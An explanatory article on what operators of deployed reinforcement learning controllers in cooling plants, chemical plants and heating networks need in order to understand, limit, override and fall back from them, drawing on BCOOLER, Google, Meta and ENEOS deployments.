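# What operators of deployed reinforcement learning controllers need to understand and intervene

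## What a learned controller does and what its operator must decide

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. It receives a numerical score for the result of each action and, over many attempts, shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Researchers first showed the method's strength in games and simulations. Companies and universities have since put learned controllers in charge of cooling plants, distillation columns, heating networks, recommendation feeds and robots. No engineer wrote the rules these controllers follow, but each system still has an operator, who is responsible for it and can accept, limit, override or stop the controller.

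An engineer can usually read a conventional controller line by line. Most learned controllers are neural networks, and an engineer can learn almost nothing from their numerical weights about why a chiller has just switched off. Operators therefore depend on other information, such as measurements, alarms, records of past behaviour and sometimes an explanation.

### From observation to action

At every step the controller receives an *observation*, a set of measurements such as water temperatures and flow rates, and returns an *action*. In a building or factory the action is often a *setpoint*, a target value that a simpler controller is meant to maintain. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Each action results in a *reward*, a number that training is designed to increase over time. For a cooling plant, a natural reward is the negative of the energy used. A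 *constraint* is a limit that the controller must stay within, whatever the reward.

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, set this out as a single optimisation problem. With the reward written out step by step, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad \text{subject to}\quad C^{k}(\pi)\le V_k,\quad k=1,\dots,K$$

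Here $\pi$ is the policy and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The sum is the *return*, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over random factors such as weather and demand. $C^k(\pi)$ is the total the policy accumulates under constraint $k$, such as minutes above a temperature limit, and $V_k$ is the maximum allowed. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-minute steps, energy used an hour from now counts at about 89% of its full weight, and energy used a day from now at about 6%.

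*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane ran on the cooling plants of two commercial facilities. The team replaced discounting of future rewards with a fixed look-ahead period, partly because facility managers understand a fixed period more easily.

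The consequences of an action arrive late, so the controller needs a way to judge the action beforehand. A *value function* supplies it. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines a state-value function as an estimate of the return from a given situation, and an action-value function as an estimate of the return after a particular action in that situation. With an action-value function, a controller can compare its options. Take an invented plant with one chiller, where the room temperature must stay at or below 24 °C and the controller can choose between three setpoints for the chilled water:

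| Water setpoint | Predicted energy, next hour | Predicted peak room temperature | Uncertainty of that peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 100 kWh | 22.9 °C | 0.2 °C |
| 7 °C | 95 kWh | 23.5 °C | 0.3 °C |
| 8 °C | 90 kWh | 23.9 °C | 0.3 °C |

All three setpoints are predicted to keep the peak within the limit, and 8 °C is predicted to use the least energy. A cautious controller adds the uncertainty to the predicted peak. That brings the peak for 8 °C to 24.2 °C, which is above the limit, so the controller chooses 7 °C instead. An operator who sees only the chosen setpoint might reasonably conclude that the controller is wasting 5 kWh an hour.

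The controller that Luo and colleagues describe does much the same on a larger scale. Every five minutes it reads 50 measurements and searches about 100,000 sampled combinations of setpoints and on/off commands. Its action-value function predicts each combination's energy use and the highest or lowest values that the constrained measurements would reach. The controller drops combinations that seem likely to break a limit and usually takes the best of the rest. Sometimes it deliberately favours a more uncertain option to collect informative data, so an action that looks odd may be an experiment.

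This design enforces limits on actions directly, because the program never sends a forbidden setpoint, but it keeps measurements within their limits only to the extent that its predictions are accurate. The team also retrained the model every day on all the data to date, so an operator who had learned how the controller behaved one month could not assume that it would behave the same way the next.

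### What works beneath the policy

In plants and buildings, a learned controller rarely acts alone. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one that supervises a heating network in a research factory in Germany. The learned controller decides which heat sources run and at what setpoint, while local controllers still sequence the pumps and valves and regulate temperatures. If the temperature in the middle of a storage tank leaves its permitted band (45 to 85 °C while the factory is in production), the automation system restores the older rule-based controller. That controller is the *fallback*, the safe controller or state to which a system returns when the learned controller is off. The learned controller resumes once the temperature is back inside the band.

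The policy can also control equipment more directly. At a Japanese synthetic-rubber company's butadiene plant, a learned controller took over two purification-tower valves that operators had been adjusting about every 15 minutes. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators first spent six months in *advisory mode*, reviewing the controller's recommendations and entering the accepted ones by hand. The company then moved to *closed-loop control*, in which actions take effect without a person approving each one. Rule-based limits still bounded the controller, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active.

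Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes alarms, trips and interlocks by what they do. An alarm alerts a person to a condition that needs timely assessment or action. A trip automatically returns the plant to a safe state when the plant passes a set point related to its safe limits. An interlock blocks control actions that might start a hazard, whether they come from a person or a control system. HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, because the failure of a shared sensor or power supply could disable both at once.

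For a well-designed system, the regulator typically assumes a one-in-ten chance that an operator will fail to take the correct action when a situation demands it. Exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one in a hundred. "The operator can always switch it off" is therefore a weak safety argument by itself, even if the operator understands the policy perfectly.

Layering makes it harder to see what the policy is doing. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, the building management system checked each action for safety and could modify it before passing it to the equipment. The chillers' behavior could therefore differ from the policy's output, and an operator who sees only one of the two may attribute a problem to the wrong layer.

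### Who the operators are, and how long they have

The word "operator" covers people with very different jobs.

| Operator | What the person answers for | Ways to step in | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift staff in a control room | Safe and steady running during the shift | Reject a recommendation, change a setpoint, switch to the fallback | Minutes |
| Control engineers and facility managers | Limits, energy use, comfort or product quality | Change constraints, order retraining, withdraw the controller | Hours to weeks |
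| Chip designers | A circuit layout that works once manufactured | Edit or reject the finished layout | Set by the design schedule |
| Ranking engineers | What a recommender system shows its users | Change the reward, restore an earlier model | Days to weeks |
| Robot supervisors | A machine moving among objects and people | Stop it, steer it, correct it | Seconds |

The time a controller takes to choose each action is a poor guide to how long its operator has to decide. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that a robot or a recommender system may have to compute each action within milliseconds, while a building controller can take minutes. Nobody can approve individual actions every few milliseconds, so a robot's supervisor watches the whole movement and has to judge within seconds where it is heading.

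Control rooms have older rules of thumb for alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says alarms should leave staff enough time to complete a defined response before conditions escalate. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a page by the consultancy The Petro Solutions, gives a typical minimum of 10 to 15 minutes for responses made from the control room. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an industry guideline of at most one alarm every ten minutes, on average, in steady operation. That allows 72 in a twelve-hour shift, including any alerts a learned controller adds.

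The timescales within a single cooling plant can span most of this range. Luo and colleagues found that a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, whereas the order in which the chillers start could change only every few weeks. They did not let the controller set the starting order because its timescale was so different.

A controller can keep affecting people and equipment during the weeks its operator has to decide. In a recommender system, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out, the true reward may take weeks to determine, and users see the recommendations throughout. Buildings have a milder version of this problem. In *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) observe that serious failures are rare in buildings because thermal mass and interlocks absorb most errors, but nobody can undo wasted energy or equipment wear.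 Chip designers are in the easiest position, since a layout does no physical harm before manufacture.

### Five questions for an operator

In an early statement of what operators lack, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' 2019 paper listed explainability as the seventh of nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning in practice. They wrote that the people who own and run real systems "need to be reassured about the controllers' intentions" and need insight into failures. This is especially important when a policy finds an unexpected way to control a system, because the people involved need to understand its longer-term intent before they will support it. After an error, someone has to be able to trace its origin.

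The passage is short and offers no interviews or survey of operators as evidence. It proposes judging an explanation by whether people understand the policy's intent, perhaps by testing online crowd workers, who are not plant staff. The sequel, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), supplied formal definitions and test environments for every obstacle except explainability, eight of the nine. Researchers could now use a common benchmark to measure how well an algorithm copes with delays or noisy sensors, but not whether an operator understood it.

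A more practical starting point is the set of decisions that operators face. The sorting below is an editorial one, and the lines could reasonably fall elsewhere:

1. Is the system within its limits?
2. Is odd behaviour a fault or an improvement?
3. What will the controller do next?
4. What happens if I take over now?
5. What must be changed so that this does not recur?

An operator can check whether a controller is staying within its limits using measurements and a list of those limits, without understanding the neural network. The list is the harder part because, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn, operators often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them. They also recommend counting violations of each constraint separately, since a single total can hide the one that matters. The policy may not be the cause of a violation. In trials by Luo and colleagues, some limits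 were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too.

**Telling faults from improvements.** The same team found that its policy sometimes made the water that carries heat away from the chillers colder than the conventional controller would have. This made the cooling towers use more power, but the chillers saved more than that, so the plant used less overall. Someone watching only the towers would have taken this for a fault. Sometimes unusual behavior comes mainly from something other than the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) checked the controller's actions and traced unexpected indoor temperatures in a Madrid home mainly to strong spring sun. An operator who misjudges unusual behavior can let a fault continue or lose the benefit of an improvement. Lademann and colleagues expect that even a well-performing policy may lose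 operators' acceptance if its patterns differ too much from the familiar ones.

A policy gives an action for the present observation, and its later actions depend on observations it has not yet received. A value function is of limited help, since it may predict that the water will stay below its temperature limit for the next hour without indicating which chillers will start or stop. To predict what the controller will do next, an operator needs a simulation of the plant and policy together, or a policy simple enough to work through by hand.

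**Take over now?** An operator who takes over inherits the plant as the learned controller left it, including the stored heat, the running machines and whatever the policy had prepared for. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned and the conventional controller, and they excluded the two hours after each switch from their comparison so that one controller's effects would not be counted towards the other. Long automatic operation may also have dulled the operator's skill and attention. The operator also needs to know whether the learned controller will resume control by itself, as it does in the German heating network.

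Stopping the controller ends an incident but doesn't fix its cause, so the operator must also decide what to change. The cause may lie in a sensor, a missing constraint, the reward or the training data, and each needs a different repair. In the heating network, the policy failed to exploit changes in the price of electricity. Lademann and colleagues suspected three connected causes: the policy received no forecasts, the reward may have given long-term costs too little weight, and the discount factor shrank future rewards too far. They had full access to their own controller and still hadn't established the cause. Shift staff would have had less information to work with.

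Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mostly ask explanations to cover the controller's intent and the origin of errors. Checking limits and planning a takeover depend more on instruments, alarms and a well-tested fallback than on explanations. Zech and colleagues describe a broader set of needs for facility managers, who are legally responsible for safety and comfort. These managers must understand why the system made a decision, override it when necessary and explain failures to tenants or regulators. A manager who distrusts the system will disable it, however well it performed in tests.

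### Who reports the evidence

Field evidence is scarce. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, cites an earlier survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the reinforcement learning studies tested a controller in a real building.

Most of the existing evidence comes from the people who built the systems. Employees of DeepMind, Google and Trane wrote the cooling paper. The account of the chemical plant is an article sponsored by Yokogawa, the automation supplier that developed the controller with the plant's owner. It reports a talk that a manager from the owner gave at a Yokogawa conference. Zech and colleagues draw on their own two projects in Austria and state that they used no formal empirical method. Such authors know the details best, but many of them also have a product or project to defend.

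Their reports are still useful, and some are frank. Lademann and colleagues, writing about a deployment by members of their own group, report that the learned controller did better than the rule-based one in simulation but worse in the real factory, where its shortfall below the target temperature was 3.5 °C, compared with 1.1 °C for the rule-based controller. It is harder to find out what operators saw and did, because papers about energy savings have little reason to describe a control-room screen. The staff may have had a good screen even if the paper never mentions it.

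## Operator limits and fallback in cooling plants

Google's data centres are a partial exception, because public accounts describe some of what staff could see, what they asked for and how they could retake control of the cooling plant.

### From advice to direct control at Google

Google's first system only gave advice. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe three sets of neural networks trained on historical sensor data. One set predicted power usage effectiveness, the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. The other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that recommended actions would keep the plant within its limits. The post reports a 40% cut in cooling energy. It shows results from one test day, when efficiency improved sharply after the team turned the recommendations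 on and worsened again after they turned them off.

Operators prompted the move to closed-loop control, according to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). They had learned some new practices from the earlier system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the plant could save as much energy without the manual work. Nothing in this request suggests that they had come to understand how the networks reached their answers, though they had about two years' experience of the advice. Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centres, told MIT Technology Review that managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about delegating more (*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018).

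In the 2018 system, a program in the cloud reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sends its choice to the data centre. The local control system checks the action and carries it out. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms around this loop:

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the program has low confidence |
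| Two-layer verification | Checks an action against the operators' list of limits, then against the local control system's own limits |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches of the safety constraints |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state after a breach |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program and the plant in contact |
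| Backup rules | Run the plant conventionally when AI control is off |
| Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time and overrules its actions |

Operators contribute to this design mainly by writing limits and deciding when to leave AI control. They can do both without knowing why the program chooses one action over another. If the two checks in the second row rely on the same thermometer, they are less independent than they look, since one wrong reading could get past both.

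The MIT Technology Review article reports that a data centre manager could watch the system work, see its confidence in the changes it was about to make, and intervene. A confidence level helps operators decide which actions to check, but it does not explain those actions, and a program can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

The team also confined the program to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over historical performance rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Because the baseline is historical, changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the improvement.

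**Colder water in winter.** The new system surprised its operators. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, described how it had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Gao gave another example in written answers for Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*. The engineers had not thought of reducing the flow of the water that carries heat out of the cooling system, because the conventional approach was to increase it. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), relaying a report in Data Center Knowledge, describes how the system changed the plant's settings at a Midwestern site under a tornado watch. The operators found the change counterintuitive, but closer scrutiny showed that it saved energy under those conditions.

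In each case a single setting looked wrong by the usual rule, and the benefit appeared only in the energy use of the whole plant. An operator who could see the setting, the plant's energy use, and an estimate of its energy use under the conventional rules could have judged fairly quickly whether the action was a mistake. Google or its staff chose which surprises to discuss, and all of these were improvements, so they don't show how often an odd-looking action turned out to be a fault.

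Whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning is somewhat disputed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count it without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, who include several Google employees, describe the core algorithm of their own reinforcement learning controller as similar to the one in Google's data centres, which seems like decent evidence that Google's system counts. The labels also overlap. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, presents a separate Google controller for server-floor temperature and airflow as an application of reinforcement learning. Operators face the same problem under either name, because the controller uses learned predictions to choose its actions.

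### How BCOOLER chooses an action

Luo and colleagues call their controller BCOOLER, and they describe it in far more detail than Google has given for its data centres. It ran the chiller plant of a university campus and that of a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each five-minute cycle goes as follows:

1. The program reads its 50 measurements, which the team selected from 176, and has about a minute to reach a decision.
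2. Hand-written rules decide how many chillers should run. A chiller may not switch on or off more than once every two hours, and the networks look only 15 minutes ahead.
3. The program generates up to about 100,000 combinations of the other settings, such as water temperatures, flows and numbers of pumps. All of them respect the limits on actions, and most stay close to the current settings.
4. Ten neural networks predict each combination's average power use and its effect on the constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes.
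5. The program removes every combination that seems likely to break a limit.
6. It usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted power use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks.

For upper limits, the last two steps amount to

$$a_t=\arg\min_{a\in A_t}\bigl[\mu_E(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_E(a)\bigr],\qquad A_t=\{a:\ \mu_k(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_k(a)\le u_k\ \text{for every } k\}$$

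Here $\mu_E(a)$ is the ten networks' average prediction of power use for action $a$, and $\sigma_E(a)$ is the standard deviation of their predictions. The symbols $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the same quantities for constrained measurement $k$, and $u_k$ is its upper limit. The team set $\alpha$, the weight on disagreement, to 1. For a lower limit, the program subtracts the disagreement instead of adding it.

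Suppose, with invented numbers, that two combinations survive the removal step. The networks' predictions average 500 kW for the first, with a standard deviation of 5 kW, and 490 kW for the second, with a standard deviation of 20 kW. The scores are 505 and 510, so the program picks the first, although its average prediction is worse.

In a random 5% of cycles, used for experiments, the sign of the penalty flips, so disagreement counts in an action's favour. The scores in the example become 495 and 470, and the program chooses at random, with better odds for the lower score. There are 288 five-minute cycles in a day, so this happens about 14 times on each day that BCOOLER is in control. Exploratory actions go through the same removal step as the others, so the networks predict that they are safe. But an operator trying to understand one would not find an energy-saving reason for it, and an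 "exploring" label on the screen would make the search unnecessary.

Disagreement among the ten networks is a sensible warning sign because networks that start from different random weights tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce. But all ten learn from the same records, so if a sensor has been wrong for months, they will learn the same wrong relationship, and their agreement will make their predictions seem more reliable than they are.

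### Limits that left no legal action

BCOOLER had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on observations, such as the temperature of the supplied water. The program can guarantee that its actions stay within their limits, but it can only predict whether the observations will.

The facility managers could easily look at a situation and say whether something was wrong with it. They had much more trouble listing every such situation in advance, and they had never had to write their limits as inequalities before. Some of the results were complicated. One constraint had the form

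$$t_1\le\min\Bigl(h_3,\;3+\max\bigl(h_1,\min(l_1,\;l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2))\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $t_1$ is a temperature and the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values that a manager had picked. In words, the allowed temperature slides between $h_1$ and $l_1$ as $o_1$ changes, gains 3 degrees of slack and can never exceed $h_3$. The team considered replacing firm limits on measurements with penalties, but found it very hard to get people to name a price for each breach.

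Constraints that are each reasonable can be impossible to satisfy together. In an invented example, one rule requires a water flow of at least 2,000 gallons a minute whenever two chillers run, and another caps the flow at 1,800 whenever only one pump is on. With two chillers and one pump running, no flow satisfies both rules. BCOOLER had real conflicts like this. In some cycles the program produced no action, and the engineers found that successive rounds of removing actions had left none to choose from. They identified the conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to fix them.

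When the list of legal actions is empty, the plant returns to Trane's rule-based baseline controller. From the control room, this would look like the learned controller dropping out while the plant was running normally. The operator would need to know why, preferably with the names of the conflicting limits. Managers picked the values for some constraints, so a small change to one of them could in principle cause a dropout weeks later, when the weather made the conflicting rules apply at the same time. Software could test a new limit against past conditions before accepting it and warn the manager if it would have left no legal action.

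The baseline controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER's commands had no effect until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. A breach beyond a set tolerance ended AI control automatically. Either the DeepMind and Google team or Trane could also end it if BCOOLER's recommendations made them uncomfortable. After a manual switch-off, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

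These dropouts also helped reveal data faults. The team had automatic checks for problems such as missing readings, but it noticed some faults only through close monitoring or because BCOOLER had lost control of the plant.

### What the engineers inspected

The most informative inspection was of how the networks' predictions changed with each action. It revealed a serious fault that did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores.

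The baseline controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings hardly varied in the historical data. A network could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and the building's demand alone, and some early models ignored the actions completely. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing between actions. The penalty for disagreement would not have helped, because if all ten networks ignore the actions, their average prediction and their disagreement are the same for every candidate action.

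Luo and colleagues borrowed the unit test, a small check of one piece of behaviour, from software engineering. They took a recorded situation, changed only one action and compared the change in the model's prediction with the change they expected from expert knowledge and past data. One test raised and lowered a chiller's 42°F temperature setpoint by half a degree. Others changed the number of chillers running. In mild weather, running two chillers used more energy than running one when the building needed 200 tons of cooling (about 700 kW), but less when it needed 800 tons.

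The team built up a few dozen of these relationships and combined the results into one score:

$$\text{score}=\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\mathbb{E}_{d}\,\frac{|\hat{\Delta}_{d,r}-\Delta_{d,r}|}{n_r}\right]$$

For relationship $r$ in situation $d$, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change, $\Delta$ is the expected change, and $n_r$ puts different quantities on a common scale. A lower score is better. A model that ignores actions predicts no change, so its error on each test is the full expected change. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

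To fix the fault, the engineers cut the number of inputs and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs and their own parts of the network. They sometimes accepted lower ordinary accuracy to get predictions that responded better to actions. The network still did not capture some relationships, including the effect of the condenser water pumps on total energy use. The engineers therefore trained only on the more varied data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, and left out about ten times as much data from the baseline controller.

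These tests were for the developers, but a plant engineer could understand them without knowing anything about neural networks, and could suggest new ones. People must know the right answer beforehand, so the tests would not have shown whether an unfamiliar strategy, like the colder winter water, was a good idea.

A second routine inspection covers some of that gap. The team regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with the baseline controller's to confirm that BCOOLER was working properly and to learn how it saved energy. For example, they noticed that BCOOLER used colder condenser water, which stood out because the baseline controller kept that setpoint fixed. They also found that some of BCOOLER's constraints were too strict. Several times, the baseline controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it, so the team and Trane relaxed them.

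The third aid to understanding was the fixed planning horizon. Luo and colleagues chose it partly to help facility managers, although they report no test of whether it did. They also had technical reasons, such as the need to predict the highest and lowest values of constrained measurements. BCOOLER's predictions stop after 15 minutes and give every minute equal weight. A manager can at least state BCOOLER's aim in one sentence: use as little energy as possible over the next 15 minutes without breaking a limit. But the predictions leave out any benefit or harm that arrives later, so hand-written rules had to set how many chillers ran.

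### A chiller set above the limit

BCOOLER learned to set a chiller to 47°F, which would alarm a careful operator because the water supplied to the building had an upper limit of 45°F (7.2°C).

The 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the shared pipe that all the chillers feed. Each chiller controls its temperature with its own sensor, and this chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe. A setpoint of 45°F therefore gave 43°F in the pipe, colder than necessary. BCOOLER had learned the offset from data, so it raised the setpoint to 47°F to bring the pipe to 45°F.

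An operator looking at the chiller would see a setpoint and a measured temperature both at 47°F, apparently over the limit. To judge the action, the operator would need to know which sensor the limit applies to, what that sensor reads, and whether the 2°F difference between the two sensors is stable. Luo and colleagues checked such differences by plotting the two sensors' readings against each other when only one chiller was running, since both should then measure the same water. Even perfectly calibrated sensors might differ slightly, because they sit at different points in the pipework.

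The operator would also need a third measurement, such as one from a reference thermometer, to know which sensor is wrong, because the difference between the two readings doesn't show this. Luo and colleagues treat the case as a successful correction, which is right if the chiller's sensor reads too high. But if the pipe's sensor reads too low, the water really is at 47°F, and BCOOLER satisfies the written constraint while breaking the limit the managers meant.

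What would happen if a technician then recalibrated the faulty sensor? The paper does not work through this case, so the following is an inference. It assumes that the setpoint stays at 47°F:

| | Chiller's sensor read 2°F too high | Pipe's sensor read 2°F too low |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe reading before repair | 45°F | 45°F |
| True temperature before repair | 45°F | 47°F |
| Pipe reading after repair | 47°F | 47°F |
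| True temperature after repair | 47°F | 47°F |

In both cases, the screen would show a sudden breach of 2°F right after maintenance that was supposed to make the plant more accurate. In the first case the repair has made the water warmer, while in the second the water was already too warm and the repair only revealed it.

BCOOLER would probably adjust slowly, even with daily retraining, because one new day adds only about 3% to a month of records. Its networks would still associate a setpoint of 47°F with 45°F in the pipe, and their predictions might agree because they all learned from the old data. If the breach exceeded the tolerance, the automatic rule would return the plant to the baseline controller. Otherwise, the water could stay slightly too warm until retraining corrected the networks or somebody intervened.

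A baseline controller that sets the chiller to 45°F would not have this problem, because the pipe would be at 45°F after either repair. It would therefore make sense to switch to the baseline controller before recalibrating, and to correct or discard the older data before switching back. To do this, the maintenance staff would need to know that the learned controller depends on the error they are about to remove. Recalibration during BCOOLER's trials produced a large jump in the readings, although Luo and colleagues do not report that it caused a breach.

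### Savings and later deployments

The evidence that BCOOLER saved energy is better than a comparison with last year's bills, because BCOOLER and the baseline controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The team grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time the plant had spent in each group. Energy use under BCOOLER was 9% lower at the campus and 13% lower at the commercial building. Trane had tuned its baseline controller before the trials, so the savings over an average plant might be larger.

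It is less clear how far the result extends to a full year, because the trials took place as the seasons were changing. BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, presumably because equipment near full capacity leaves little to optimise. The team also fixed software during the trials and could not separate the effect of any one change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

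More recent projects have tested controllers in working data centres. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. *Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy on existing records, without experiments on the plant and, in this case, without a simulator. The policy set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit every five minutes. It ran for more than 2,000 hours in total without breaching the temperature limit. For each unit of energy the servers consumed, it used 14–21% less cooling energy than the conventional feedback controllers.

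Those percentages cover only the air-cooling units. In one room, the units' average power fell from about 24 kW to 20 kW, while the servers used about 550 kW. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider. This could have shifted work to the chillers, but Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the pumps or the water temperature upstream. They compared periods with similar server loads instead of alternating controllers daily, so their comparison is somewhat weaker than BCOOLER's. The data centre services company Global Data Solutions helped fund the work, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

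The data centre's operator limited the policy to 4 of the 11 units in a room at first, then 6, before letting it run all of them. Until then, the other units stayed under conventional control and could presumably have compensated for a mistake. Before each deployment, the researchers also did open-loop inspections, examining the policy's proposed actions without letting them take effect. Once in control, the system sent the units the average of the policy's last five outputs. This smooths the fans' behaviour, but a sudden change in the policy's output takes 20 minutes to reach the equipment in full.

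Zhan and colleagues handle limits quite differently from BCOOLER. They put the temperature limit into the reward, where each cold-aisle sensor adds a penalty proportional to

$$\ln\bigl(1+\exp(T-\rho)\bigr)$$

with $T$ the measured temperature and $\rho$ the limit. The penalty is 0.31 at one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above. The policy thus learns to keep its distance, but nothing in the formula forbids a breach. For the person who answers for the limit, the difference matters. A manager who tightened one of BCOOLER's limits would affect the next five-minute decision, because the program applies the limits when it chooses. A limit inside the reward has already shaped the policy, so changing it would normally mean retraining. On a small test rig with 22 servers, two other learned controllers used less energy than this one but let the temperature exceed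 the limit, so an operator comparing products by energy savings alone could pick the wrong one.

Meta trains its controller in a simulator. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a pilot that began in 2021 put a learned policy in direct control of one setpoint, the amount of air supplied to the servers. At one pilot region, the fans used 20% less energy on average and water use fell by 4%. At the time of the paper, Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres. In an earlier post, Meta (2022) reported that the simulator's supply air temperature differed from the real one by an average of 1.3°F across 24 random dates. That error is small compared with the permitted range of 65–85°F, but it matters near either end.

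Supervision is much simpler when the controller has only one setpoint. Meta's post includes a one-week chart that plots the policy's airflow setpoint against the one the original building management system would have used, so anyone can see where the two differ. The same chart would need 12 pairs of lines for BCOOLER and 22 for the larger Chinese server room. A simulator could also let operators try out a situation before it happens, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulator's match to the building.

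*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the sophistication of the methods. In *The intelligent loop*, an analysis for the data centre advisory body Uptime Institute, Talib (2025) mentions a reinforcement learning system at Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre that cut costs by 11–15%. Talib warns that operators may restrict AI to an advisory role, or disable it, if they cannot see the reasons for its decisions, and recommends explanations such as small decision trees or scores for the influence of each input. Such explanations may help, but the article cites no case in which one helped an operator. The faults in BCOOLER were found by simpler methods, mainly tests of cause and effect and comparisons with the baseline controller.

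Talib also asks whether a plant should be able to run safely, if less efficiently, without its AI. Google and the BCOOLER team both kept the conventional rules ready so that their plants could. In BCOOLER's trials those rules ran the plant every other day, so the staff regularly saw that the fallback worked. In a permanent deployment, they would lose that proof unless someone scheduled regular days without the learned controller, which would give up some of the savings.

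## Staged handover in chemical plants, heating networks and balloons

Staged handover gives a learned controller authority over a plant one step at a time, with a check at each step that can send it back. Google's move from advice to direct control was one example. At the Japanese butadiene plant, the owner and Yokogawa went through four stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
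|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The policy learns by trial and error on a model of the plant | Instability, and behaviour in rare conditions that engineers create on purpose | Whatever the model gets wrong or leaves out |
| Engineering review | Engineers compare the policy's proposed actions with plant records and their own knowledge | Actions that break known rules or bring no clear benefit | What those actions would have led to |
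| Advisory mode | Operators carry out the recommendations they accept | Disagreements with experienced staff, and faults in live data | The effects of refused recommendations |
| Closed-loop control within limits | The policy's actions take effect directly | How the policy and the plant behave together | Conditions that have not yet occurred |

Engineering review is limited because plant records show only what followed from the actions operators took. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the liquid level in a column was 53% and the target was 50%. The operator opened a valve by two points, and the policy would have opened it by five. An engineer can judge whether five points was a sensible response to 53%. But the next record shows the level after the two-point move, so from then on the engineer is testing the policy in situations that its own actions might never have produced.

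Advisory mode helps because accepted recommendations change the real plant. But operators will tend to refuse the strangest recommendations, so nobody learns what those would have done.

### Thirty trials and six months of review

The butadiene column separates two substances with nearly the same boiling point. Product quality depends on a steady liquid level, but the column runs partly on waste heat from other processes, and that heat supply varies. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a Yokogawa vice president, also lists rain and daily temperature swings as disturbances. Conventional automatic control could not balance all these factors, so operators adjusted two valves by hand. The column's owner, ENEOS Materials, was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. In a talk reported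 by Control Global, its manager Yoshiro Sakura said the company had looked for a process of this kind and had not wanted to replace conventional controllers that already worked well.

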